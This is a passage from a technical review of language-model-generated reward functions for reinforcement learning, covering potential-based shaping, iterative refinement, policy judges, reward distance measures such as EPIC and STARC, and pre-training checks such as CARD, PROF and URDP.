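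The terms in the formula also cancel less completely than the proof requires. At each step, the formula rates the states before and after the step against the same subgoal. Suppose the agent picks up the key and the subgoal changes from "get the key" to "open the door". The agent has just received credit for a key rating of nearly 1, but the next step subtracts the door rating, which may be only 0.1. No later step subtracts the difference, so it acts as an ordinary bonus for completing a subgoal. Rating the new state against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation. The three-state check has no subgoals, so it could not reveal the problem.

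That check also appears to give the final state a nonzero potential. When Φ is 1 everywhere, Hounwanou and colleagues report that the best policy has a value of 0.71. If the final state had a potential of 0, as the cancellation requires, the value would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The nonzero potential did not change the best policy in their example, but it could where an episode can also end in failure. For example, if Φ measured closeness to the goal, an agent that fell into lava next to the goal would keep the reward for getting so close.

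Müller and Kudenko (2026) provide evidence from actual training in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They showed a vision-language model pairs of images from robot tasks and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a neural network on the answers and used its output as the potential Φ, which they set to zero at the end of each episode. For comparison, they trained another network on the same kind of answers and added its output directly to the sparse reward.

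The researchers compared the methods on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. On five of the tasks, the vision-language model chose the right image between 55% and 75% of the time, and potential-based shaping sped up learning on all five. The direct reward did about as well on two of them and interfered with learning on the other three. On the remaining two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the model's answers were no better than chance. Potential-based shaping still did slightly better than the sparse reward alone, while the direct reward could do worse.

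Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model's answers on the door task with labels of known accuracy and trained 20 policies at each level. When most labels were wrong, the agents tended to start more slowly than agents given only the sparse reward. They still learned the task, even when every label was wrong, and eventually did better than those agents, perhaps because the extra rewards made them explore more. Learning became clearly faster once at least 60% of the labels were correct. The theory predicts this pattern, but agents on a harder task might not recover from a slow start in the time available.

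Potential-based shaping's guarantee to preserve the best policy is useful only if the sparse reward already expresses the goal. If that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the wrong policy. Eureka-style rewards often replace the environment's reward altogether, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

### How much refinement repairs

Instead of restricting the form of the reward, researchers can let the model write it freely and then correct it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* gives each reward a trial run of up to 500 episodes. The next prompt contains the code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings from the diagnostic program, and a short list of common faults to avoid. After up to three rounds, the researchers train a new policy for 3,000 episodes on the final reward. The table gives average success rates over the last 100 of those episodes, from ten runs per task, each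 with its own generated reward.

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After refinement | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

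First-draft rewards did not always work better than no shaping. On LavaGap, where the agent must cross a strip of lava through a gap, they made no difference on average. They lowered success by 14 percentage points on the easy 5-by-5 Door Key and by 7 on FourRooms, where even the refined rewards did worse than no shaping.

On DoorKey-8×8, the success rates of first drafts had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, close to the largest possible for an average of 58%, so most drafts must have led to almost complete success or almost complete failure. To separate the effect of the reward from luck in training, the researchers trained policies on each of five generated rewards, using the same five random seeds. They attributed 96% of the variance in success to the choice of reward, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%. On KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key in another room,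 the estimate was 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%. Even the low end of the DoorKey-8×8 interval makes the reward the main source of variation, but the KeyCorridor interval is too wide to show whether the same is true there.

Refinement uses up to 1,500 more episodes than a first draft, but the extra training does not explain its advantage on DoorKey-8×8. With 4,500 episodes, agents succeeded 4.7% of the time without shaping and 57.9% of the time with first drafts. Asking the model again without guidance did not explain the advantage either. When the researchers removed the warnings and the list of common faults and told the model only that its results were poor, success after refinement fell to 69% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12% on KeyCorridor.

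Much of the benefit seems to come from the list, which is the same for every reward. It includes advice not to add bonuses at every step and a reminder of what the action numbers mean. With the list but no warnings about the particular reward, success was 88% on DoorKey-8×8 and 71% on KeyCorridor. The full method scored 10 and 16 points higher, but the intervals for both differences include zero. If general advice accounts for most of the benefit, a designer could put it in the first prompt and might not need the later rounds.

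The prompt-matched comparison tests this possibility by giving first drafts the same information as refinement. The researchers ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks, using ten pairs of runs for each. The effect of refinement varied with the model and the task, and none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, especially when results vary this much, but the large improvements in the table no longer look like a general advantage of refinement.

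Selection also competes well with refinement. Writing three independent rewards, giving each a trial run and keeping the best led to 92% success on DoorKey-8×8 and 60% on KeyCorridor, and matched refinement on UnlockPickup. A small search with four model calls and the same total number of episodes as refinement reached 98% on DoorKey-8×8, against 95% for refinement, and 62% on KeyCorridor, against 47%, although neither difference was statistically clear. The table's 87% for KeyCorridor is well above both this 47% and the average success in several other reruns of the default method, which ranged from 35% to 71% with three to five seeds each.

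The warnings can also do harm. In two simulated walking and running tasks, the environment did not record success, so the program received a success rate of zero alongside a high reward and reported reward hacking in every round. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced the faulty test with one based on trends in the return, which stopped the false alarms but produced no reliable improvement. On Hopper, one of the two tasks, agents trained without reward shaping reached an average return of 882 when given as many episodes as the original refinement procedure used in total, compared with 525 for that procedure.

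The case for refinement is therefore strongest on tasks like DoorKey-8×8, where a program can measure success and a bad reward usually has an identifiable fault. Even there, listing the known faults in the first prompt and choosing among a few drafts may achieve most of the gain. Diagnosis should have a clearer advantage when all the drafts share the same mistake, such as a misread action number, because there is then no good draft to choose. None of these experiments tests that case separately.

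## Choosing among rewards by judging the trained policies

Training on several generated rewards and keeping the best one works only if the designer can tell which policy is best. As a proxy for the true objective, the designer may use a score from the simulator, a person's or a model's opinion of a video of the policy, or a metric that a language model wrote for the task. These measures are based on different information about the policy's behaviour, and the search can select only for what its measure detects.

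### Scores from inside the simulator

A program computes the benchmark score and the reference reward from the simulator's internal state, which includes exact positions, speeds and forces that a camera would not show. Both take little compute and always give the same result for the same episode, but they don't measure anything their designers left out. For example, Meta-World counts an episode as a success if the success test passes on at least one step, so an arm that pushes an object onto its target and then knocks it away would still be counted as successful.

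A reference reward is a riskier measure than a success test, because its author wrote it to help a policy learn and it usually gives credit for partial progress. In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, the reference reward for walking multiplies terms for upright posture, a forward speed of about one metre per second, and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps.

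### Two people and 257 video clips

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares such scores with human judgement. Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of policies from the reward searches, covering 22 tasks, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected) on five-point scales. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's own scores for the same episodes, both rescaled from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the ratings and the scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

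| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax (physical care) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench (walk and crawl) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

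The averages suggest that the low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench have different causes. On Assistax, people's ratings were more generous than the benchmark's. The robot's arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video often did not show whether the tool was touching the right place, so the program's scores were based on better information than people's ratings were.

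People judged the policies much more harshly on HumanoidBench, and the reward seems to be at fault. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned comparable reward, so the reward itself gives high scores to such movements, and the problem is not just that reinforcement learning happened to find strange policies.

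One Assistax policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, also did well on its reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they were evidently too weak to prevent this. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent human preferences, so anyone who computed that reward could have noticed a problem.

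The study is small, and both raters helped write the paper and knew the tasks well. Only 24 clips have completion ratings from both raters, and only 17 have naturalness ratings from both. On those clips, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings. A few clear cases are enough to show that a high score can accompany bad behaviour, but the sample is too small to show how common this is.

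### A model that watches the policy

The judge in RDA, the system from Lee and colleagues, receives images from an episode, the code of the reward function, and the value of each reward term at each recorded step. The images let it detect faults that a success test misses, like the robot that leaned its chest against the package, but they don't show what happens between them. The judge in the *Bird's-Eye View* experiments received 20 frames per episode, or one for every 50 steps of a humanoid task, so a short, violent movement could fall entirely between two frames.

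The reward values fill some of these gaps, but they come from the reward that the judge is supposed to assess. If a term called "hand contact" measures something else, a high value could mislead the judge into thinking the hand made contact. The values can also reveal whether a policy succeeded. In Lee and colleagues' printed example, where a robot plugs in a charger, the generated reward calls the benchmark's own success test and records the result as one of its terms. RDA never ranks policies by the benchmark score, but its judge may be able to tell from this term whether the policy passed the test. The judge would not have this information on a task with no success test.

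To measure how well policies followed their instructions, Lee and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4.1, rate five videos of each policy, four times each. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's policies averaged 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's and 0.25 for policies trained on the human-written rewards. In the package task, RDA reached full success early in the search, when the rating was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the rating to 0.68, but the success rate alone would have given no reason to continue the search. These figures show only that one model gave higher ratings to policies chosen by another model from the same developer. People did not rate the videos, so the results would not reveal errors that the two models share.

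*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares Claude Opus 5 with people as judges of trained policies. The human completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was poor, middling or good. Claude did about as well as people on poor policies and slightly better on middling ones, but its average difference on good policies was about 0.42. Faults in the benchmark score could explain some of that difference, but they would have affected the human figure too. The researchers suggest that Claude's less accurate ratings of good policies could limit how good a policy an unsupervised search can find. ERA-U still placed second overall, which shows that the ratings are useful.

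Human inspection was also needed to find problems with the judge's inputs. The judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers noticed this only when people looked at the clips, and then re-recorded them.

### Pairwise preferences in a racing game

Two policies are often easier to compare than to score. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, based their search for reward functions on such comparisons. They wanted an agent for the video game Gran Turismo 7 that would win races "while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", a goal with no obvious formula.

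Each of the search's four rounds trains five policies. GPT-4.1 compares all ten possible pairs, using video and a record of the car's states and actions. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the preferences into a strength b for each policy, chosen so that the formula

P(i beats j) = exp(bᵢ) ÷ (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ))

fits the observed choices as well as possible. Two policies of equal strength each win half the time, and a lead of 1 corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. When every pair meets exactly once, as here, the ranking is the same as counting wins. The model becomes more useful when some pairs meet more often than others.

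To check the preferences, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare policies from ten of the rounds. People agreed with each other 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time using video and data, 71% using data alone and 63% using video alone, compared with 50% for guessing. The people saw only the video, so the model was much worse than they were at judging from video, and a judge like this depends on someone having recorded the relevant numbers.

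Sportsmanship is hard to score, so Ma, Subramanian and colleagues set limits on how long a valid final agent could spend touching other cars and how long it could spend off the course. Each limit was the highest figure among five agents trained on Sony's expert-designed reward. When a person commented on each round's winner, all ten searches produced a valid agent. When a language model wrote the comments, only three did, although the same preference judge chose the winners. With human comments but only one reward per round, eight did. The comments therefore seem to have mattered more for good conduct than the choice among five policies, although one of the authors wrote all the human comments.

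### Metrics that the language model invents

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes LEARN-Opt, a system in which a language model also decides how to measure success. The model receives a description of the task and of each number the robot observes. Once the first policies have run, it proposes a metric, writes code to compute it from a table of recorded observations and actions, and writes more code to rank the candidates. It does this three times, and the three resulting programs vote on the winner of each round. The programs use exact numbers but no video, and they cannot measure anything missing from the table.

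The researchers ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five tasks, then ran a version that used human-written metrics. On Ant, where a four-legged robot has to run fast, the average speed was 6.27 with the metrics LEARN-Opt invented and 8.12 with the human-written ones. The standard deviation across runs was 2.40 with the invented metrics and 0.42 with the human-written ones, which suggests that some invented metrics badly misdirected the search. On a cabinet-opening task, the choice of metric made almost no difference.

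The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs was comparable to or better than the best of Eureka's on most tasks, but the researchers used human-written metrics to identify the best run. A user without such a metric would have ten final rewards and no equally reliable way to choose among them. The average run better indicates what that user could expect. With new random seeds, the average runs of both LEARN-Opt and Eureka did worse than the human-written reward on all five tasks.

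### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even an unbiased judge will overrate the policy it ranks first. Suppose a search trains 16 equally good policies, and the judge's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 16 errors is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above zero, so the winner looks about 0.18 better than it is. With 80 policies, it looks about 0.24 better.

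Real candidates differ in quality, so selection usually helps. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's rating is about 0.25 above the average, and about half of that lead reflects better quality. Averaging n independent ratings of each policy divides the random error by √n, so four ratings would cut the 0.18 in the first example to 0.09. A designer can also rate the winner again after choosing it and report only the new rating.

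Luck in training causes the same problem, and rating a policy repeatedly does not remove it. LEARN-Opt's searches trained every candidate with one fixed random seed. On Ant, the rewards chosen with human-written metrics gave an average speed of 8.12 with that seed, compared with 7.04 for the original human-written reward. With four new seeds, the average fell to 7.01. The fast policies already trained are still usable, but the chosen rewards offer no advantage for training new ones. Eureka's rewards did not show this drop on Ant, so the size of the effect depends on the search.

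A blind spot differs from random error because the judge makes the same mistake every time. Suppose 15 policies have a true quality of 0.5, and one that pushes the box with its chest has a true quality of 0.4 but is rated 0.7 on average. With one rating per policy and the same random error as before, the worse policy wins about 60% of the time. With 16 ratings per policy, it wins almost every time, because averaging reduces the random errors that sometimes let a better policy win. A second model helps only if it does not share the blind spot. A force reading, another camera angle or a person may supply the missing information.

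### Failures that judges miss

A search may also make its judge less reliable as it improves the policy. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports that as a policy improves, it can fail less often, but its remaining failures are harder for a fixed visual judge to detect. For example, if an early policy fails in 50 of 100 episodes and the judge detects 45 of those failures, five are wrongly counted as successes. If a later policy fails in only ten of 100 episodes but the judge detects only three of those failures, seven are wrongly counted as successes, even though the policy is much better. The paper recommends testing judges on the failures that remain and reporting how many there are.

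Training a judge to spot failures has not solved the problem. *FailBench* (2026) tested judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Five of the fine-tuned models could be compared directly with the models they started from, and all five did worse.

Judges are also poor at explaining what went wrong, which matters when a system uses the explanation to revise a reward. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asked four models to classify the outcomes of 200 attempts by each of three robot policies. The best model averaged 52%, and none exceeded about 63% on any policy. When the gripper had touched nothing, the models often reported that it had touched an object and tried to grasp it. A designer relying on that report might adjust the reward for grasping when the robot had not yet learned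 to reach the object.

Judges struggle with long records even when they only have to read text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested judges on 1,171 pairs of records from language agents that use software tools. In many pairs, the worse record looked almost as good as the better one. The best judge averaged about 70% accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply on inputs above 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), where several judges did worse than guessing. GPT-5, the model that RDA uses, was right on 46% of the 73 pairs from hard planning tasks with several turns, but this sample is too small to distinguish its accuracy from guessing.

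In some of their errors, judges consistently favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls, repeated a call that had just failed, or completed a plan after the user had changed the request. Repeated ratings would not remove these preferences. The correct answers came mainly from a panel of other language models, but people checked 291 pairs and agreed well with one another. The results concern text agents and may not apply to robot videos, where the judge faces different problems.

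### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

A policy's score also depends on the algorithm that trained it, so a search can choose a reward that works well only with that algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls such a reward overfitted, meaning that it beats some alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

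Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water, varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the learning algorithm. The rankings of the rewards were largely uncorrelated across these variations. They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same kind of grid. Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward to their other choices, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the intended task. Booth and colleagues attribute some of these mistakes to experts treating the reward as a grade for each action, when the agent maximises the total. The many small bonuses in the generated MiniGrid rewards reflect a similar mistake.

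The designers in this study were people, so trial and error is not a weakness peculiar to language models. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. Researchers described how they had designed the rewards for eight publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. This is a fair objection to comparing generated rewards with an idealised human expert, but it does not make the generated rewards more reliable. An automated search can also try hundreds of candidates with one algorithm, which gives it more opportunities to overfit than a person usually has.

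Automation makes it easier to check whether a reward is overfitted to one learning algorithm, because retraining on the final reward with a second algorithm takes only computation. LEARN-Opt's final test changed the random seed but kept the same algorithm, so it could not detect this overfitting.

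## Checking a reward function before training on it

Finding faults in a reward function by training a policy on it is expensive, and it can be dangerous when training involves a real robot or a patient. A designer can look for faults beforehand by comparing the candidate with a reward function they already trust, or by applying it to recorded behaviour and seeing which episodes score highest. The comparison is difficult because reward functions that look very different can lead to the same policy.

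### Different numbers, same policies

Two possible rewards for the corridor, with γ = 0.9, are a door reward and a time penalty. The door reward gives 1 for opening the door and 0 for every other step. The time penalty gives 0 for opening the door and −0.1 for every other step. The two functions give different values at every step, but they rank all policies in the same order because a policy's discounted return is always 1 higher under the door reward. For example, an agent that opens the door on its eighth action gets 0.48 from the door reward and −0.52 from the time penalty, and an agent that takes twenty actions gets 0.14 and −0.86.

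The time penalty is the door reward plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 in every state until the episode ends. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So does redistributing reward among the states an action might lead to, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for reaching one and 0 for the other is equivalent to 0.5 for either. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

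Two reward functions can also be numerically close and still lead to opposite behavior. If one gives +0.001 for opening the door and an otherwise identical one gives -0.001, they never differ by more than 0.002, but an agent trained on the second would learn to leave the door shut.

A better measure of the difference is regret, the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π under the true reward, π₁ is the best policy for the true reward and π₂ is the best policy for the candidate, then

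regret = J(π₁) − J(π₂)

With the repeated key bonus, the policy that maximizes the reward function picks up and drops the key forever. Its true return is 0, and the best possible is 0.48, so the regret is 0.48. Dividing the regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns removes the effect of scale, and here gives 1, the maximum.

### Three distances between rewards

Calculating regret directly requires the best policy for each reward, which the designer wanted to avoid computing. EPIC, DARD and STARC estimate how different two rewards are without training a policy on either. Each measure first canonicalises the rewards, which means converting them to a standard form with any shaping removed. It then removes differences of scale and calculates the distance between the results.

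EPIC comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Gleave and colleagues. For a transition from state s to state s′ by action a, its standard form is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are random states and actions from distributions that the user chooses, and E is the average over them. If R contains the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the averages contain the same potentials with opposite signs, so everything involving Φ cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards across many transitions, which ignores scale, and converts it to a distance:

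√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. In *Bird's-Eye View*, the distance was 0.2 for generated rewards, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, and 0.65 for random ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.16.

EPIC does not use the transition function, so a user can compute it without knowing how the environment works. But its averages include moves that can never happen, such as jumping from one end of the corridor to the other. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of start state, action and end state. An agent that moves one square at a time can experience fewer than 400 of them. If the designer has reward values only for recorded moves,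 the missing values can badly distort the averages. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a variant with extra averaging terms to reduce this distortion.

DARD, from Wulfe and colleagues, replaces most of the random jumps with moves that the transition function allows. It still has one term for moving from a possible successor of s to a possible successor of s′, and that move may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which every action moves the agent to the next state in a cycle. There, two rewards that are zero on every possible move but differ on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance, even though every policy gets zero reward under both.

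STARC is a family of measures that also removes differences that average out over chance. One version uses the standard form

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a next state drawn from the environment and V is the expected return from a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The formula gives the advantage of each action, or how much better it is than what the fixed policy would do on average. The user divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

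| Measure | What it needs from the environment | What it guarantees about regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Nothing, but it needs reward values for impossible moves | An upper limit that depends on the size of the reward's numbers |
| DARD | The transition function | No proven limit |
| STARC | Samples of transitions and an estimate of V | Upper and lower limits, relative to the range of possible returns |

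EPIC's guarantee means that regret approaches zero as the distance does. But the limit grows with the size of the numbers in the true reward, and shaping with a large potential can make those numbers huge without changing what is at stake. For STARC, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the candidate reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. This covers any change of policy that the candidate counts as an improvement, so it also applies to training that stops early. They prove a matching lower limit, which means that a large distance always implies some pair of policies with substantial regret. The upper limit is useful only when U × d is less than 1, since no policy can lose more than the whole range.

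Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC and DARD each had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and the corresponding version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86. Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, when the true distance was 0. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, with the exact opposite reward at 1.71 and two other rewards in between. Estimating V also takes computation, and Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that this partly defeats the purpose of avoiding training.

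These results are compatible with the *Bird's-Eye View* finding that EPIC distance had almost no correlation with a trained policy's score, because regret in the random environments was measured for optimal policies, while the robot policies came from training runs of limited length. EPIC distance ignores shaping, so it does not measure how easy a reward is to learn from. The distance between a sparse reward and a helpfully shaped copy is zero, yet an agent might solve the task with the shaped reward and never find the goal with the sparse one.

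A more basic limitation is that all three measures need a true reward function for comparison. This is reasonable for research on known tasks, or when the true reward is too sparse to train on, but the measures can't be used for a goal that nobody has managed to write as a reward function.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

People can often rank behaviour even when they cannot define a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use this in the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. A person ranks several trajectories, the reward function gives each one a return, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

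(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q is the number in opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement.

In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. They add a fourth option with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This gamble has a higher return than staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. Five of the six pairs of options are in the right order and one is not, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

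Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1, because the reward orders the three certain outcomes correctly. Only the gamble reveals that the penalty for crashing is too small. The penalty would have to exceed 90 to make parking the better choice. Comparing rankings of individual episodes can therefore miss a fault that matters a great deal when an agent has to weigh risks.

Scaling and shaping do not affect the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The proof assumes infinite episodes. If a recording is cut off midway, shaping also adds a term that depends on the potential of the last state, which could change the order of the trajectories.

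Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, using a 4-by-4 version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, presented as an expert's, and chose between pairs of reward functions. A choice was correct if that reward function had led to better policies across three learning algorithms and a range of settings. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw each one's coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well.

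The improvement is large, and it came on a task where it is hard to predict a reward's effect by reading it. But the ranking came from the task's own evaluation measure, so it had none of a real expert's mistakes or inconsistencies, and participants did not have to produce it themselves. The study shows that the coefficient helps people choose when good preferences are available, but not how well it works with unreliable ones.

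### Rewards for tasks too costly to sample

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient to evaluate rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic. Its system, EARS, designs a reward without running the environment. Two language models first discuss the task and write a small set of measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. The system then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes by choosing a total for each feature, collects judgements of which outcome in each pair is better, and calculates feature weights that fit those judgements.

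The table shows results when a language model answered those questions using a realistic written description of the goal. In the direct method, included for comparison, a model wrote the reward from the same description. Each task has two alternative true rewards, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Task | What the true reward emphasises | Direct method | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Balance between infections and restrictions | −0.37 | −0.43 |
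| Pandemic | Strict, steady restrictions | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin | Low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin | Low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | Speed and safe distances | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Traffic | Speed alone | 0.94 | 0.95 |

If there are no ties, a coefficient of −0.43 means that the reward ranked only about 29% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. More detail in the description did not reliably help the direct method. It still scored −0.14 on the first pandemic goal and 0.21 on the first insulin goal when given detailed descriptions that another model wrote from the true reward's code. EARS scored 0.32 and 0.84 with the same descriptions. Designers using either method for tasks with competing aims would have good reason to check the resulting reward.

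Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards, because training was resource-intensive and finding the best policies was infeasible. They argue that the coefficient is a strong measure of alignment if the trajectories are numerous and diverse enough. Each evaluation used 500 trajectories, all from agents at various stages of training on the true reward. These include poor attempts at the right goal, but they may not include the behavior an agent would learn from a faulty reward. A high coefficient is therefore weaker evidence about the final policy than one would expect from 500 trajectories.

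### Checks inside reward-design systems

Some systems use similar tests to decide which generated rewards to train on. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, CARD. It always trains on the first reward, then stores the resulting trajectories and labels them as successes or failures. Each revised reward must rank successes above failures with at least 80% accuracy. If it doesn't, CARD skips training and sends details of the ranking errors to the language model.

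CARD compares the average reward per step because successful episodes often end early, and a long failure could otherwise collect a higher total. But the agent maximises the total. In the corridor with the repeated key bonus, an agent that keeps collecting the bonus for 100 steps earns 2.13 in total, or 0.02 per step, while the fastest route to the door earns 0.88, or 0.11 per step. CARD's test would approve this reward even with the 100-step episode in its store. Averaging hides faults that make an agent avoid finishing, such as reward flooding.

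The test also needs at least one success and one failure, so it can't help on a task that no policy has solved yet. CARD's rewards still matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of 12 robot tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed each kind of feedback in turn on three tasks, performance fell every time. This result supports telling the model about ranking errors, but it doesn't measure how often the test rejects a good reward or passes a bad one.

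*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the designer has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot run the environment. It needs one expert trajectory and makes 10,000 copies of it with small random changes to the observations and actions. A reward's dominance score is the average of two fractions: the share of recorded trajectories that the reward scores no higher than the expert's, within a small tolerance, and the share of altered copies that it scores lower. A language model writes five rewards, and PROF picks the one with the highest dominance score, then asks for improved versions.

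On nine datasets of simulated robots walking and running, policies trained on PROF's rewards had a total score of 725, compared with 692 for the original rewards. Performance peaked after one round of improvement on these tasks and after two on maze tasks, then declined. PROF keeps all earlier candidates, so the best dominance score can never fall between rounds. The decline therefore means the dominance score had stopped being a good guide to performance, and Sun and colleagues suggest reward hacking as one cause. For example, a reward could beat most of the altered copies just by penalising jerky movement, whether or not it measured progress on the task.

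### Disagreement between generated programs

If a language model writes the same reward several times, differences between the versions may reveal where it is unsure. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (URDP; Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward term an uncertainty score equal to 1 minus the share of sampled programs that contain a near-identical term. A term that appears in 12 of 16 programs therefore scores 0.25. URDP discards redundant programs before training and tunes the terms' weights with a separate numerical search.

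Across 35 robot tasks, URDP needed about half as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best result. Part of that gain came from tuning weights. Reward terms with uncertainty scores above 0.9 were often useful ideas missing from the human-written rewards, so the scores were not a reliable sign of error. On a task with a robot hand, removing these terms made the policies worse. URDP therefore spends more of its tuning budget on uncertain programs.

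*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) describes a different response to uncertainty, in which the model rewrites terms that have little in common with other versions and the system keeps the most consistent alternative. This step reduced the training needed to reach a given performance by 20% on average. It could also remove the unusual terms that Yang and colleagues found valuable, but neither paper compares the two systems directly.

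Agreement among reward programs doesn't prove that they are correct. If a model misunderstands MiniGrid's action numbers, all 16 programs may contain the same mistake and receive low uncertainty scores. Measures of text similarity can also miss a serious difference. Changing `reward += 0.02` to `reward -= 0.02` turns a bonus into a penalty, but a 51-character line with this change is still about 98% identical by edit distance, above URDP's 95% threshold for treating terms as the same. These scores help avoid duplicate training runs, but they don't measure how the reward ranks behaviour.

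### Behaviour missing from the store

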